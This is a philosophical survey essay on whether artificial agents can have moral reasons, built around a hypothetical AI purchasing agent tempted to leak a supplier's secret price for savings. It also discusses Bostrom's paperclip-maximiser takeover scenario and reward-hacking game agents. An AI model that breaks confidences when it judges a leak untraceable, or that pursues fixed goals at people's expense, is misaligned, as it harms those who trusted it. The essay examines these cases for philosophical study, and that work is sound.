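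This seems to make bad action impossible. If behaviour counts as action only when it follows such principles, an agent that breaks them hasn't acted at all, let alone badly. Korsgaard replies that action comes in degrees, and that a bad action unifies the agent less well and is to that extent less of an action. Silverstein objects that the standard for actions would then apply less to an action the worse it is. He quotes an earlier remark of Railton's that dismissing someone who breaks such principles as "not one of us" is "xenophobia, not criticism". The first supplier would still have reason to complain even if the system that leaked its price was not fully an agent.

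David Velleman's theory leaves more room for error. He holds that behaviour counts as action if a drive to understand what one is doing regulates it. An action is correct if it achieves this understanding, so someone can act and still get it wrong. But Silverstein doubts that having an aim is enough to give anyone a reason. A knife made of cotton is a bad knife, but this gives a knife-maker no reason to use steel unless somebody needs to cut something. Similarly, the drive for self-knowledge moves all agents, but Velleman still has to explain why it bears on what they ought to do. Silverstein thinks constitutivists can answer this only by adding a separate account of what reasons are.

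Even if they succeed, the aim of self-knowledge may not favour morality. If the purchasing agent leaks the price and knows it is doing so to save $50,000, it understands itself very well. It would have trouble making sense of the leak only if it already thought of itself as an agent that keeps its word.

### Agents and shmagents

The best-known objection to constitutivism about morality comes from David Enoch. He asked why anyone should be an agent rather than a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without the commitments that constitutivists attribute to agents. Similarly, the rules and aim of chess give you no reason to move your bishop diagonally if you have no reason to play.

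Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, discusses two common replies. One is that nobody can opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess. If you ask whether to be an agent, or try to stop being one, you are already deliberating and acting, so the standards of agency apply to you.

Leffler answers that a being could have been a shmagent from the start. A Martian's beliefs and desires might move it directly, without any commitment to principles that could be universal laws. The Martian might still be intelligent, reflect on what it does and prefer some things to others, so we would expect moral norms to apply to it. But a theory that derives those norms from commitments the Martian lacks can't explain why they apply. Artificial agents make this problem practical, since an engineer could try to build a negotiator with the Martian's psychology.

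The other reply is that being an agent is valuable. Leffler objects that constitutivists would have to show that it is more valuable than being any similar kind of shmagent. Suppose a murderer comes to the door every Tuesday to ask whether your friend is inside, and Korsgaard's principle forbids lying to him. A being that followed her principle every day except Tuesday could lie and save the friend. On her theory it would not be an agent, but if agency is valuable because of happiness, it would be better to be that shmagent. Someone designing a machine could build either one, and would need a reason to prefer the agent.

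Leffler argues mainly against constitutivism about coherence, including the instrumental principle. One can imagine a being that follows that principle except at two o'clock on Tuesday mornings. So Enoch's question creates a problem for anyone who uses it to dismiss moral norms but assumes that every agent must be instrumentally rational. If "why be an agent?" is a fair challenge to the rule against deception, it is also fair against the rule that the purchasing agent should protect its discount, at least when the defence of either rule is that agency requires it.

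### The orthogonality thesis

Some of these arguments suggest that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to have decent goals. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis conflicts with this. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals of any kind, could go with almost any final goal. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

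The philosopher Steve Petersen expressed doubts about this in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017). He argues that a superintelligence with complex final goals would have to learn them, which would involve reasoning about what they are. It would also see that there are no sharp lines between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasoning about its own goals might become ethical reasoning. This is somewhat plausible for the purchasing agent. To work out what the firm means by "cheap", it has to consider who will use the pumps and for how long, and with forty copies running it may be unclear where one agent's goals end and another's begin. But the agent could learn what the firm wants, and have goals that blur into those of its copies, without coming to care about the villagers.

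Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a similar doubt. People can ask whether their goals make sense, so a system that reasons better than people should be able to recognise that making endless paperclips isn't worthwhile. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that the ability to answer moral questions is different from the motivation to act on the answers. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in following them. If it wants only paperclips, it will usually have no instrumental reason to change its goal, because changing it would probably mean fewer paperclips. (Southan and colleagues argued that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational, but this doesn't give it a motive to do so.)

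People sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drive to eat or breathe, which people don't reason themselves out of. Alternatively, reasoning may be able to change people's goals but not those of AI systems, because training fixes the systems' goals independently of their intelligence.

Olle Häggström constructed an argument against the orthogonality thesis from positions in metaethics. If there are objective moral truths and we can know them, a superintelligence would know them too. If *moral internalism* is also true, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, so the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards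 internalism. Dung notes that people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism, so probably fewer held both views.

Dung thinks this argument misreads internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A professor might lecture brilliantly on why lying is wrong but feel no reluctance to lie. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges lying to be wrong. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, they would likewise conclude that it hadn't made a real moral judgment, but the superintelligence would be no less dangerous.

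Dung also cites evidence from AI research, where developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to pursue almost any reward, including pointless ones. For example, systems that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing as the designers intended. This shows that a system can be skilled at a game without having sensible goals, but Railton's hypothesis is about much more general abilities. Dung leaves open whether developers could train such abilities using any reward they chose, and whether the argument applies to systems trained in other ways.

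Dung points out that Railton's hypothesis is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Railton claims at most that intelligent agents will tend to become ethically sensitive, and the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Distinguishing ability from motivation doesn't fully answer Railton either, because he defines ethical sensitivity as responding appropriately to things like harm, not just detecting them. If that whole capacity develops with intelligence, some motivation would come with it. But Railton has better evidence that intelligence helps agents detect harm than that it makes them care about it.

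Korsgaard's theory conflicts with the thesis more directly. If every agent has to act on principles that could be universal laws, an agent can't combine great intelligence with a goal that requires breaking those principles. Her defenders could say that the paperclip maximiser isn't an agent, but it would still be dangerous. Velleman's theory conflicts with the thesis much less, because agents who all want to understand themselves can differ in everything else they want.

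Gewirth's argument mainly limits how agents may pursue their goals. A superintelligence could respect everyone's rights and still have making paperclips as its only goal. The argument would rule out a goal like enslaving everyone, but only for agents that act as consistency requires. *After Orthogonality* rejects the idea that rational agents have final goals, though it allows that optimisers with such goals may also be a natural kind of agent.

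The orthogonality thesis doesn't undermine arguments that start from whatever goal an agent already has, such as Railton's claim that people are worth more as partners, Chai and Railton's case for mutual restraint, and Arvan's argument about agents that worry about their futures. Even a machine that wants only paperclips might need an engineer to tell it the truth about steel. If the thesis is true, these arguments matter more, because nobody can rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

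## Whether the authority of morality excludes instrumental grounds

Suppose one of these arguments works, and wanting cheap pumps gives the purchasing agent a reason to keep the first supplier's price secret. Many philosophers would say this is the wrong kind of reason. They think moral norms have *intrinsic authority*, meaning they bind an agent whatever its ends, and a reason that depends on wanting pumps applies only to an agent that wants them. This objection is hard to assess because people use "authority" for several different things.

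### Four senses of authority

Someone who says that the norm against breaking promises has authority over the purchasing agent may mean any of these:

- *Application*: the norm applies to the agent whatever its ends, so the agent breaks it by leaking the price.
- *Reason-giving*: the norm gives the agent a reason to keep quiet, whatever its ends.
- *Outweighing*: that reason is stronger than the agent's reasons to leak.
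- *Exclusion*: the agent should leave some of its reasons to leak out of account, however strong they are.

A norm can give you a reason that doesn't outweigh your other reasons. If you promised to meet a friend for lunch, you have a reason to go, but your daughter's broken arm is a stronger reason not to.

Exclusion is less familiar than outweighing. Suppose the promise counts against leaking as much as a loss of $80,000 would. The agent should then keep the secret when leaking it would save $50,000, and leak it when doing so would save $90,000. If the promise instead excludes savings from consideration, the agent should ignore the money in both cases.

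Joseph Raz developed this idea in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), where he defined an *exclusionary reason* as a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Ann has until midnight to accept an investment, but she is too tired to trust her judgment, so she turns it down without assessing it. Her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on whatever merits the investment has. Raz thought that promises and orders also work this way, and that each excludes only some reasons. A promise of secrecy might exclude profit but not danger to life, which would explain how a moral constraint can hold against any amount of money and still give way in an emergency.

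Ann's reason is instrumental because she wants to invest well and expects to invest badly if she decides while tired. So norms that rest on an agent's ends can also exclude reasons. The agent that kept underestimating its risk of discovery, and so did better with a rule against lying, is in Ann's position. Its instrumental reason supports the rule, and the rule excludes other reasons, at least while the agent's estimates remain unreliable. This is possible even though an instrumental reason is only as strong as its contribution to an end, which had seemed to rule out exclusion.

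### Foot's comparison with etiquette

Application is the easiest kind of authority to establish, and philosophers have often thought that a norm that applies to an agent also gives that agent a reason to comply. They follow Kant, who distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people how to get something they want, from categorical ones, which apply regardless of what people want. In *Why Does Kant Think That Moral Requirements Are Categorical Imperatives?*, Mejia (2016) gives the example of a criminal. The imperative "lie to the police" presupposes that she wants to get away with her crime and that lying would help, but "don't lie" presupposes neither. The purchasing agent's instrumental reason for secrecy likewise presupposes that it wants cheap pumps and that the supplier might discover a leak.

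Philippa Foot (1972), in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, agrees that the moral "should" doesn't depend on what people want. If you tell a traveller he should take a certain train because you think he is going home, you withdraw the advice when you learn that he isn't. But if you tell someone he shouldn't cheat, you don't withdraw that when you learn that he would gain from cheating.

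But Foot points out that the rules of etiquette and of clubs also apply to people regardless of their ends. By the rules of etiquette, one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if one thinks this is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't withdraw the remark on hearing that the member will resign tomorrow and that he doesn't care what the club thinks. Yet the member may have no reason to comply. So a norm that applies to people regardless of their ends may not give all of them a reason to follow it.

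Foot finds nothing else that sets morality apart. She thinks a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is a villain but not inconsistent, since he never accepted its rules as his own. He needn't be irrational either, because irrational people defeat their own purposes and he may be achieving all of his. She suspects that talk of morality's "binding force" only expresses a feeling that strict moral teaching produces. People can feel that they *have to* be moral, just as they can feel as if they are falling without believing that they are moving downwards.

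If Foot is right, an agent that leaks information when nobody could trace the leak has broken a norm that applies to it, and the supplier can call the agent dishonest, but the agent may have had no reason to keep quiet.

Foot thought people could have reasons to be moral other than self-interest. A man who simply wants to relieve other people's suffering already has the end that belongs to charity. Someone who wants to live openly with his neighbours has a reason to be honest even in the rare case where honesty does no foreseeable good. She admits that people might stop caring about such things, but notes that the citizens of besieged Leningrad weren't troubled by the thought that only their shared loyalty stood between them and the Germans. There is more cause for worry with an artificial agent, because a firm can replace its ends overnight, whereas those citizens had good evidence that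 their neighbours would still love the city the following week.

One could resist the comparison by arguing that etiquette does give people reasons. *Doing What's Done* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes Foot's attitude to etiquette as hard to understand. It opens with a P. G. Wodehouse passage whose narrator is grateful for the code that stops a father from kicking a fellow guest who has kissed his daughter. The code is useful to the narrator, but the father needs his own reason to follow it. He may have one, such as respect for his hosts, but it would come from what he owes them or cares about, not from etiquette alone.

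Foot changed her mind more than once. In the late 1950s she thought it necessary to show that virtue benefits the virtuous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* reports that she revised her position on whether moral judgments necessarily supply reasons.

### McDowell's reply

*Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst 2022) defends John McDowell's 1978 answer to Foot and draws on a point McDowell took from D. Z. Phillips, that members who find a club's rules tiresome can resign, but nobody can resign from morality. That is true, but it again concerns whom the rules apply to, not whether those people have reason to follow them. If a law required everyone on Earth to own a green hat, nobody could resign from it, but most people would have no reason to own one except to avoid the penalty.

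McDowell's main reply is that a reason to act doesn't have to depend on a desire. Many followers of David Hume think facts motivate people only when combined with a desire. McDowell thinks that seeing a situation correctly can be enough to motivate them. If my words have embarrassed someone, that is a reason for me to apologise, and I don't first need a general wish to spare people embarrassment. If I come to want to apologise, it is because I have seen that reason. Two people may therefore both know that a man is blushing, while only one of them sees his situation as calling for an apology.

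Bakhurst imagines an employer, Harry, who is about to dismiss Anthony. Sukaina tells Harry that this would be wrong because it would harm Anthony. She may have to remind him that Anthony has dependants or that jobs are scarce, but she doesn't have to show that keeping Anthony would serve Harry's ends. A Kantian might object that her reason is incomplete until she explains why harm counts, preferably from a principle that binds every rational being. Bakhurst thinks her reason is sufficient as it stands, and that there is no prospect of deriving it from a supreme principle of morality.

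McDowell also holds that moral requirements can silence other considerations. *Virtuous Construal* contrasts silencing with overriding, using the example of a dinner host who would like another helping but would leave her guests short by taking it. On the overriding view, she has a reason to take it, but fairness outweighs that reason. On the paper's account of silencing, she has no reason at all to take it in that situation. Silencing therefore goes further than exclusion, since Ann's investment keeps its merits even while she refuses to consider them.

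Bakhurst adds two qualifications. A virtuous person can still understand what is attractive about an act she has no reason to do, and only sufficiently serious moral reasons silence other reasons. An accused person's innocence silences every reason of convenience for convicting him, but a good nonmoral reason can sometimes justify a trivial lie.

Mejia objects that McDowell's view isn't Kant's, partly because McDowell lets people discover moral requirements through experience, and partly because he leaves out the inner struggle that Kant thought virtue involves. Bakhurst thinks McDowell and Kant are closer on the struggle than they seem, since Kant also wrote that inclinations must be silent before duty. But even if McDowell misreads Kant, his view of reasons could still be correct.

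McDowell's reply shows that Foot's opponents have a coherent position, but it doesn't prove that they are right. He concedes that someone can fail to see a moral reason without being irrational. He and Foot could therefore agree that the purchasing agent acted dishonestly when it leaked the price, that it made no mistake in pursuing its goal, and that no argument from that goal would have stopped it. They would disagree about whether the agent failed to see a reason not to leak the price.

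### Formal and robust normativity

Philosophers now often describe this dispute by distinguishing two kinds of normativity. A standard is *formally* normative if it divides actions into correct and incorrect. It is *robustly* normative, or authoritative, if it also gives agents real reasons. Formal standards are easy to make. If someone invents the rule "never send an email containing the letter *q* on a Tuesday", the purchasing agent breaks it whenever it emails a request for a quote on a Tuesday, but the rule gives it no reason to stop.

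Singh, in *What's in an Aim?*, reports that philosophers usually treat chess and etiquette as formal, and morality and the norms of evidence as authoritative. Singh admits that it is difficult to say what this authority is without using the metaphor of "binding". *Explaining Practical Normativity* gives a more definite account, based on the role of the word "ought" in deliberation. Someone who fails to do an act that is impolite but obligatory has made a mistake outright, not just broken one standard while satisfying another. In the pump case, leaking may be correct by the standards of cheap buying and incorrect by the standards of promise-keeping, but the agent still has to either leak or not, and the robust "ought" is the one that settles which to do.

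As Singh points out against constitutivists, an aim that every agent must have might explain why a standard applies to all agents, but not why it has authority over any of them. Defenders of instrumental reasons face a similar demand to explain the authority of the instrumental principle, which philosophers also dispute.

But instrumental reasons can give weight to a standard that has none of its own. Suppose the firm's finance office wants orders on a blue form. The colour doesn't matter in itself, but orders on white forms take three weeks longer. If the agent has a reason to get the pumps soon, it has a reason to use the blue form. The arguments from mutual benefit are meant to show that promise-keeping can get its weight in the same way. Critics reply that this would give morality no more authority than the finance office's rule about forms.

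### What the argument from authority proves

We can state the critics' argument in three lines:

1. The reasons that moral norms give an agent don't depend on its ends.
2. Instrumental reasons do depend on the agent's ends.
3. So no instrumental reason is the reason that a moral norm gives.

The argument is valid, because a single reason can't both depend on an agent's ends and not depend on them. But both premises have to be stated carefully.

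If Raz is right about Annabel, her reason to buy food for her child is instrumental but doesn't depend on what she wants. The second premise would then cover only reasons that come from an agent's own ends, such as the purchasing agent's reason to protect its discount.

The premise about moral norms is also ambiguous. It might mean that moral reasons don't depend on which ends an agent has, or that they don't depend on anyone's desires at all. In *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, Leffler (2019) bases an agent's reasons on what an idealised version of that agent would desire, and argues that this gives every agent reasons to cooperate with other cooperative agents. If this argument works, some moral reasons depend on desires, but no agent can escape them by having unusual ends. The argument is ambitious, though, and easier to apply to the supplier than to villagers the agent has no dealings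 with.

Suppose we accept both premises in the sense that the critics intend. People have drawn three different conclusions from them.

The most modest claim is that instrumental reasons aren't moral reasons. This follows if a moral reason is one that a moral norm itself gives. The risk of losing the discount is then a reason for the purchasing agent to keep its promise, but not a moral one. Classifying the reason this way doesn't make it any weaker.

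A stronger conclusion is that instrumental reasons can't justify morality. This needs the further premise that a norm can be justified only by the kind of reason it gives. The offside rule in football is a counterexample to this premise, because the rule has an instrumental justification but gives officials a non-instrumental reason to act. Football has the rule because the game would be worse if attackers could wait beside the goal. But an assistant referee should raise her flag because a player was offside, without first asking whether raising it would improve the match.

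A critic can answer that morality is supposed to bind even people who don't want to take part in it. This objection succeeds if justifying the norm means showing that the purchasing agent is bound by its promise whatever it wants. Instrumental reasons can't show this, because they favour secrecy only when a breach is likely enough to be discovered. But the objection doesn't rule out justifying a norm in another sense, by showing that a particular agent or group of agents would do well to adopt it and live by it.

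Even if moral reasons differ from instrumental ones, an agent can still have instrumental reasons to keep moral norms. The $100,000 discount is at risk whether or not the promise has intrinsic authority.

Neither silencing nor exclusion supplies the missing step. McDowell thinks that a moral requirement silences considerations in favour of *violating* it, such as the $50,000 the firm would save. The risk to the discount favours keeping the promise, so his view doesn't imply that it is silenced. And if the risk is a reason the agent ought not to act on, it is still a reason.

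### Prichard on asking for a reason

Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, thinks that people shouldn't ask for a nonmoral reason to be moral. He describes someone who has always accepted his obligations, notices how much he gives up to fulfil them, and asks for proof that he really ought to. Philosophers have tried to prove it in two ways, and Prichard thinks both fail.

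Some philosophers, including Plato and Mill on Prichard's reading, argue that doing our duty makes us happier. Prichard objects that if a man asks why he should keep an agreement at a loss, and we convince him that he will gain by it in the end, we make him *want* to keep it but don't show that he ought to. By this standard, the purchasing agent's discount can't show that the agent ought to respect moral norms.

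Prichard disagrees with those who argue that we ought to do our duty because it brings about something good. He says this isn't what we think. When we recognise that we ought to pay a debt, we aren't relying on the comfort the money will bring the creditor. He adds that if the badness of pain were the reason not to hurt other people, it would equally be a reason not to hurt ourselves. Yet we think that people who hurt themselves for no reason act foolishly, not wrongly.

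Prichard believes that we grasp obligations directly, as we grasp that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Argument can only help us establish the facts first. "Why should I give him a present?" is a good question until you remember that he did you a kindness. After that, Prichard thinks, there is nothing more to say. If you come to doubt the obligation, the only remedy is to be in a situation where it arises, or to imagine one vividly. Hurka (2014), in *Underivative Duty*, thinks this makes Prichard a central figure in the history of ethics. Philosophers from Henry Sidgwick to A. C. Ewing shared his most important views, but he often stated them most forcefully and defended them best.

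One answer to Prichard is that "why should I?" can be more than one question. Prichard's doubter wants proof that he has an obligation, whereas Foot's amoral man may grant that he has one and ask what reason he has to fulfil it. Telling him that obligations are as evident as the angles of a triangle doesn't answer his question, because he doesn't deny it. Prichard could reply, much as McDowell would, that anyone who really sees an obligation sees a reason to act. But Foot disputes that claim, so Prichard can't use it to show that the amoral man's question is a mistake.

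Another difficulty is that, on Prichard's theory, it is unclear how anyone could tell whether an agent's report about an obligation expressed moral insight. Prichard says that only a developed moral being can appreciate an obligation, and that people who miss one have usually overlooked some relevant fact. The purchasing agent might list every fact about its promise and still report that it sees no obligation. Or it might report that the obligation is self-evident, having learned from human writing that people say such things.

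Prichard also leaves more room for instrumental reasons than his conclusion suggests. He says that people who pay their bills because they fear the county court have still done what they ought to do, although they haven't done it *as* they ought. The supplier wants the agent to keep quiet and isn't asking for a proof that promises bind, so an argument that makes the agent want to keep quiet is useful to it. If Prichard is right, the mistake is to offer such an argument as proof of an obligation.

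### Two reasons for one act

Moral and instrumental reasons can support the same act, and Prichard describes how the corresponding motives combine. A doctor may look after her patients out of interest in them, out of duty, or both. We can tell the two motives apart because they sometimes conflict, as when a man wants revenge but thinks he ought not to take it. So there is no reason to think they merge into one when they favor the same act. Prichard thinks the best actions come from both motives.

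Normative reasons can combine too. Suppose the promise has moral weight equal to $35,000 of savings, and a 30% chance of discovery makes the expected loss from leaking $30,000. Neither alone outweighs the $50,000 that leaking would save, but together they come to $65,000, so the agent ought to keep quiet.

This sum assumes that the two reasons add up, which reasons don't always do. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but together they may not be, because warm rain can be pleasant. The sum also assumes that the promise can be weighed against the savings. If the promise instead excludes the savings from consideration, the agent ought to keep quiet without weighing them. The risk to the discount would still be a second reason to keep quiet, and might become important if the promise turned out not to bind. For example, if the supplier had obtained the promise by lying about its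 costs, the agent might owe the supplier nothing but still stand to lose the discount.

The two kinds of reason are often connected. The county court can make a debtor pay because the law already treats the debt as an obligation. Similarly, the first supplier might withdraw its discount partly because it thinks the agent has wronged it. The agent then has an instrumental reason to keep its promise because the supplier thinks promises matter morally. The agent would have this reason even if the supplier were mistaken, or if the agent had never considered whether promises matter morally.

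This doesn't imply that an agent deserves moral credit for acting on the instrumental reason. Foot and Kant agree that a man who is honest only because it benefits him doesn't have the virtue of honesty. But a prudent reason doesn't remove a moral one, just as the doctor's salary doesn't remove her duty to her patients.

### If morality has no intrinsic authority

So far the critics have assumed that moral norms give agents reasons regardless of their ends. *Error theorists* deny this. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argues that ordinary moral judgments imply that some requirements are built into the world and give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. He thinks there are no such requirements, because they would be unlike anything else we know of and we would need a special faculty to detect them. On his view, someone who sincerely says that breaking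 a promise is wrong is saying something false.

Richard Joyce reaches a similar conclusion in *The Myth of Morality* (2001). He compares moral wrongness to the Polynesian notion of *tapu*. Roughly, something *tapu* is forbidden because of an uncleanness that can spread by contact. People who don't believe in such uncleanness should conclude that nothing is *tapu*. They can't keep the idea by using the word for whatever Polynesians forbid. Joyce thinks moral claims depend in the same way on reasons that hold whatever one's ends are, and that no such reasons exist.

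Error theorists and Foot agree that the purchasing agent may have no reason to keep quiet, but only Foot can say that the safe leak is wrong. On her view, the moral "should" doesn't need to give everyone a reason. Error theorists think it does, so they have to deny that the leak is wrong.

If error theorists are right, the first premise of the argument from authority is false, because moral norms don't give reasons of the kind it describes. The agent still has instrumental reasons to keep the norm, since a leak can cost the firm its discount. Those would be the agent's only reasons to keep it, apart from any that come from caring about others. But an error theorist has to explain why the doubts about moral reasons don't extend to the claim that agents ought to take the means to their ends.

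Mackie and Joyce both give instrumental grounds for keeping something like morality. Mackie imagines two soldiers who hold neighbouring posts under attack and face a prisoner's dilemma, in which running away is cheating. Both would benefit from being chained to their posts, and a tradition of honour can keep them there like an invisible chain.

Joyce suggests that people might keep moral thinking as a useful fiction. Someone who knows that honesty pays in the long run may still commit a small fraud that looks safe. Thinking "that would be wrong" can stop her before she starts making excuses, even if she would admit in a philosophy seminar that nothing is really wrong. An artificial agent has this reason to use the fiction only if it has a comparable weakness, such as a tendency to misjudge risks.

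### Beings with a different form of life

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta has asked whether our ethical concepts apply to beings whose form of life is very different from ours. If some of them, such as the concept of a promise, don't apply, then "it broke its promise" would be neither true nor false of such a being, as "that move was offside" is neither true nor false in chess. Graff makes a different claim, that an AI system can't have moral reasons unless it belongs to our form of life. Our ethical concepts can still apply to what a being does even if it can't have moral reasons. A dog, for example, can't have a moral reason to leave the postman alone, but the concept of harm still applies to its bite.

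Suppose an agent splits into a hundred copies each morning and merges again at night, keeping only some of the copies' memories. One day, one copy makes a promise and another releases a supplier from a debt. After the merge, the agent remembers the release but not the promise. Our idea of a promise requires someone who continues to owe something to someone else, and it isn't clear who that is here. We could extend the idea to cover this case, as we did for companies, but then we would partly be deciding how to use it.

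Some concepts probably apply to a wider range of agents than others. "Gratitude" and "loyalty" presuppose a good deal about the agent's life, while "poisoning" presupposes much less because it mainly describes what happens to the victim. Even an agent with a thoroughly alien form of life can pollute a river, killing the fish and leaving the villagers hungry.

Another problem is that such aliens might have their own practical concept, which plays the same role in their deliberation as "ought" does in ours but favours different acts. Dasgupta's *Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority* (2017) raises a related problem for philosophers who believe in non-natural moral properties, who have to explain why such a property should have authority over what anybody does. If the aliens followed another property just as faithfully, it wouldn't be enough to tell them that ours is the one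 we call "good".

Instrumental reasons require much less common ground. The supplier and the alien agent could disagree about what a promise is, or whether promises exist at all, and still both understand that the price will go up by $100 a pump if the secret gets out. But they would have to agree on whether a hint to the other supplier counts as letting the secret out.

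## The difference between conforming to a norm and treating it as binding

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. The shopkeeper may be honest only because a reputation for cheating children would be bad for trade. Kant says that such a man acts in conformity with duty but not *from* duty, so his honesty has no *moral worth*, which is the merit an action earns through its motive.

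Kant says much the same of people who help others because they enjoy it, so his point isn't only about selfishness. Barbara Herman developed a common explanation, that such motives lead to right action only by luck. Charging an honest price happens to serve the shopkeeper's interest in profit, but he might profit more by overcharging a customer who was leaving town that evening and knew nobody there.

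The purchasing agent is like the shopkeeper because it keeps its promise only while a leak would more likely than not be discovered.

Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits disagree with Kant about the motive of duty but reach the same verdict on the shopkeeper. They think an action has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Honest pricing is right because the customers trust the shopkeeper and would lose by being cheated, but those aren't his reasons for doing it. Huckleberry Finn isn't acting from duty when he helps Jim escape from slavery, since he thinks his duty is to turn Jim in. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise anyway, because he is responding to Jim as a person.

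The two views can conflict when applied to machines. Suppose the firm's instructions convince the agent that its only duty is to its employer. It concludes that it ought to leak the price, but keeps quiet because the first supplier trusted it. On Kant's view the agent deserves no credit for its silence, but on Arpaly's view it does, as Huck does. Suppose another agent keeps every promise out of respect for the rule that promises bind, but has no idea why anybody would mind a broken one. A Kantian may say that it acts from duty. Markovits would ask whether it has responded to anything that makes keeping the promise right.

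Moral worth is also different from reliability. Markovits imagines a man who risks his life to rescue strangers, but who would have left them if his dog had needed him then. She thinks the rescue has moral worth because he did it for the strangers' sake. Anyone who had to rely on him would still want to know that he would abandon them if his dog needed him.

### Whether good behaviour is enough

The first supplier gets what it wants whether an agent keeps the secret to protect its discount or because it promised to. Many people who work on machine ethics therefore aim for something less than moral worth. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, argues that artificial systems can be moral agents in a functional sense without being full moral agents. Graff (2024) defines a *functionally moral system* as one that isn't a full moral agent but reliably does the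 right thing in a certain range of situations.

To be reliable in Graff's sense, a system must be disposed to do the right thing in situations it hasn't yet met, and it must show signs of a capacity that would explain this. A clean record isn't enough, because the system's nonmoral programming may have happened to match what morality requires so far. In people, one such sign is citing appropriate moral reasons. This sign is weaker in a language model, which can cite those reasons fluently whatever caused its choice.

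The purchasing agent can meet this definition even if it pursues only discounts. Suppose the firm buys only from suppliers that share an auditor, so every leak has at least an 80% chance of discovery, and no leak would save more than $50,000. If each supplier offers a $100,000 discount for secrecy, the agent will keep all of these secrets. It will also keep the next one, for a reason that anybody can understand and check. It is then functionally moral about price secrets in this market, but it may not remain so if the firm adds a supplier that the auditor never visits.

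Graff calls functionally moral systems weak or strong depending on how wide their range is, and doubts that anyone can build strong ones with foreseeable technology. Whether a healthcare robot should alert a patient's family, for example, depends on whether the patient can decide for himself and whether his family is overbearing, which might show in their tone of voice or in how often they visit. A rule like "alert the family if they are appropriately concerned" isn't enough, because someone then has to write rules for appropriate concern.

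Weak systems seem more feasible to Graff. One might distribute medical resources within a single hospital, for example. Graff's thesis also develops numeric default logic, a formal model that could help engineers build such systems. It gives numerical values to facts and to the rules that link facts to actions, so several weak reasons can together outweigh one strong reason. Graff sketches how a system could learn the values for these rules from examples, much as a neural network learns its weights.

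For a narrow job under good supervision, conformity is often enough. A cash machine, for example, only has to dispense the right amount, and it doesn't matter why it does. Keeping a price secret is nearly as narrow a job, though the agent still has to recognise when a hint would give the price away. The more situations an agent may face, the harder it is to check its conduct in advance, and the more its reasons matter for predicting what it will do.

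### Why motives might matter anyway

Some philosophers think motives matter even if the behaviour is perfect. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) object to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that a machine can't act for the right reasons, even if it attacks only legitimate targets. They compare it with a racist soldier who fights out of hatred but kills only enemy combatants, and with a sociopath who follows the rules of war but gives moral reasons no weight. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them to war.

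The racist soldier is a poor comparison because a weapon doesn't hate anyone. The sociopath is a closer one, but it is hard to imagine him without suspecting that he will later do something terrible, which is a worry about his behaviour. Purves and colleagues also accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. The objection concerns decisions about life and death. If the purchasing agent keeps a price secret only to protect its discount, the first supplier has much less to object to.

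Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, asks what an artificial agent would need in order to deserve praise. The example is a maintenance robot called MU14, which finds a doorway blocked by Frank, a drunk colleague who won't move. The robot has a taser. Podschwadek thinks it needs three beliefs at different levels:

1. Tasering Frank would clear the doorway.
2. Tasering Frank would be morally impermissible.
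3. It is right to accept the second belief as a valid judgment on the first.

Podschwadek calls the third belief *normative endorsement*. In the pump case, the agent would believe that leaking saves money, that leaking breaks a promise, and that the promise is a valid ground for not leaking. An agent that only wants to protect its discount has a different second belief, that leaking is risky, and it can act on that belief without accepting any moral norm.

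Podschwadek concludes from this that an agent that can endorse moral rules can also reject them. An intelligent agent may find grounds to do so, because the rules sometimes conflict and leave many cases open. If its makers prevented it from ever rejecting them, it would be good only in the sense that a useful tool is good. The firm might therefore have to choose between an agent that deserves praise and one that is dependable.

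That choice may be less stark. People often find gaps in morality without giving it up. Susan Wolf has also argued that someone can deserve praise for an act she couldn't have helped doing, if she did it for the right reasons. Unlike a knife, a mother who could never bring herself to abandon her child can act for such reasons. If Wolf is right, an agent could understand why promises matter, be unable to stop caring about them, and still deserve praise for keeping them.

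Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, denies that machines could get this far. Sparrow imagines Adam, who must decide whether doctors should keep treating his comatose father, whose organs could save three people if he dies. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly thought at all, although nobody would say that of a man who used an app to work out his mortgage payments. The mortgage problem is the same whoever solves it, but Adam's dilemma is his own. Any remorse he later feels will be for his decision, not for the app's advice.

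Sparrow argues that a machine could be ethical only if its decisions were its own and we could make sense of guilt blighting its life. We see remorse in people's faces and bodies, and their lives give weight to what they say. A machine could print any number of apologies without giving us a way to tell real remorse from an imitation.

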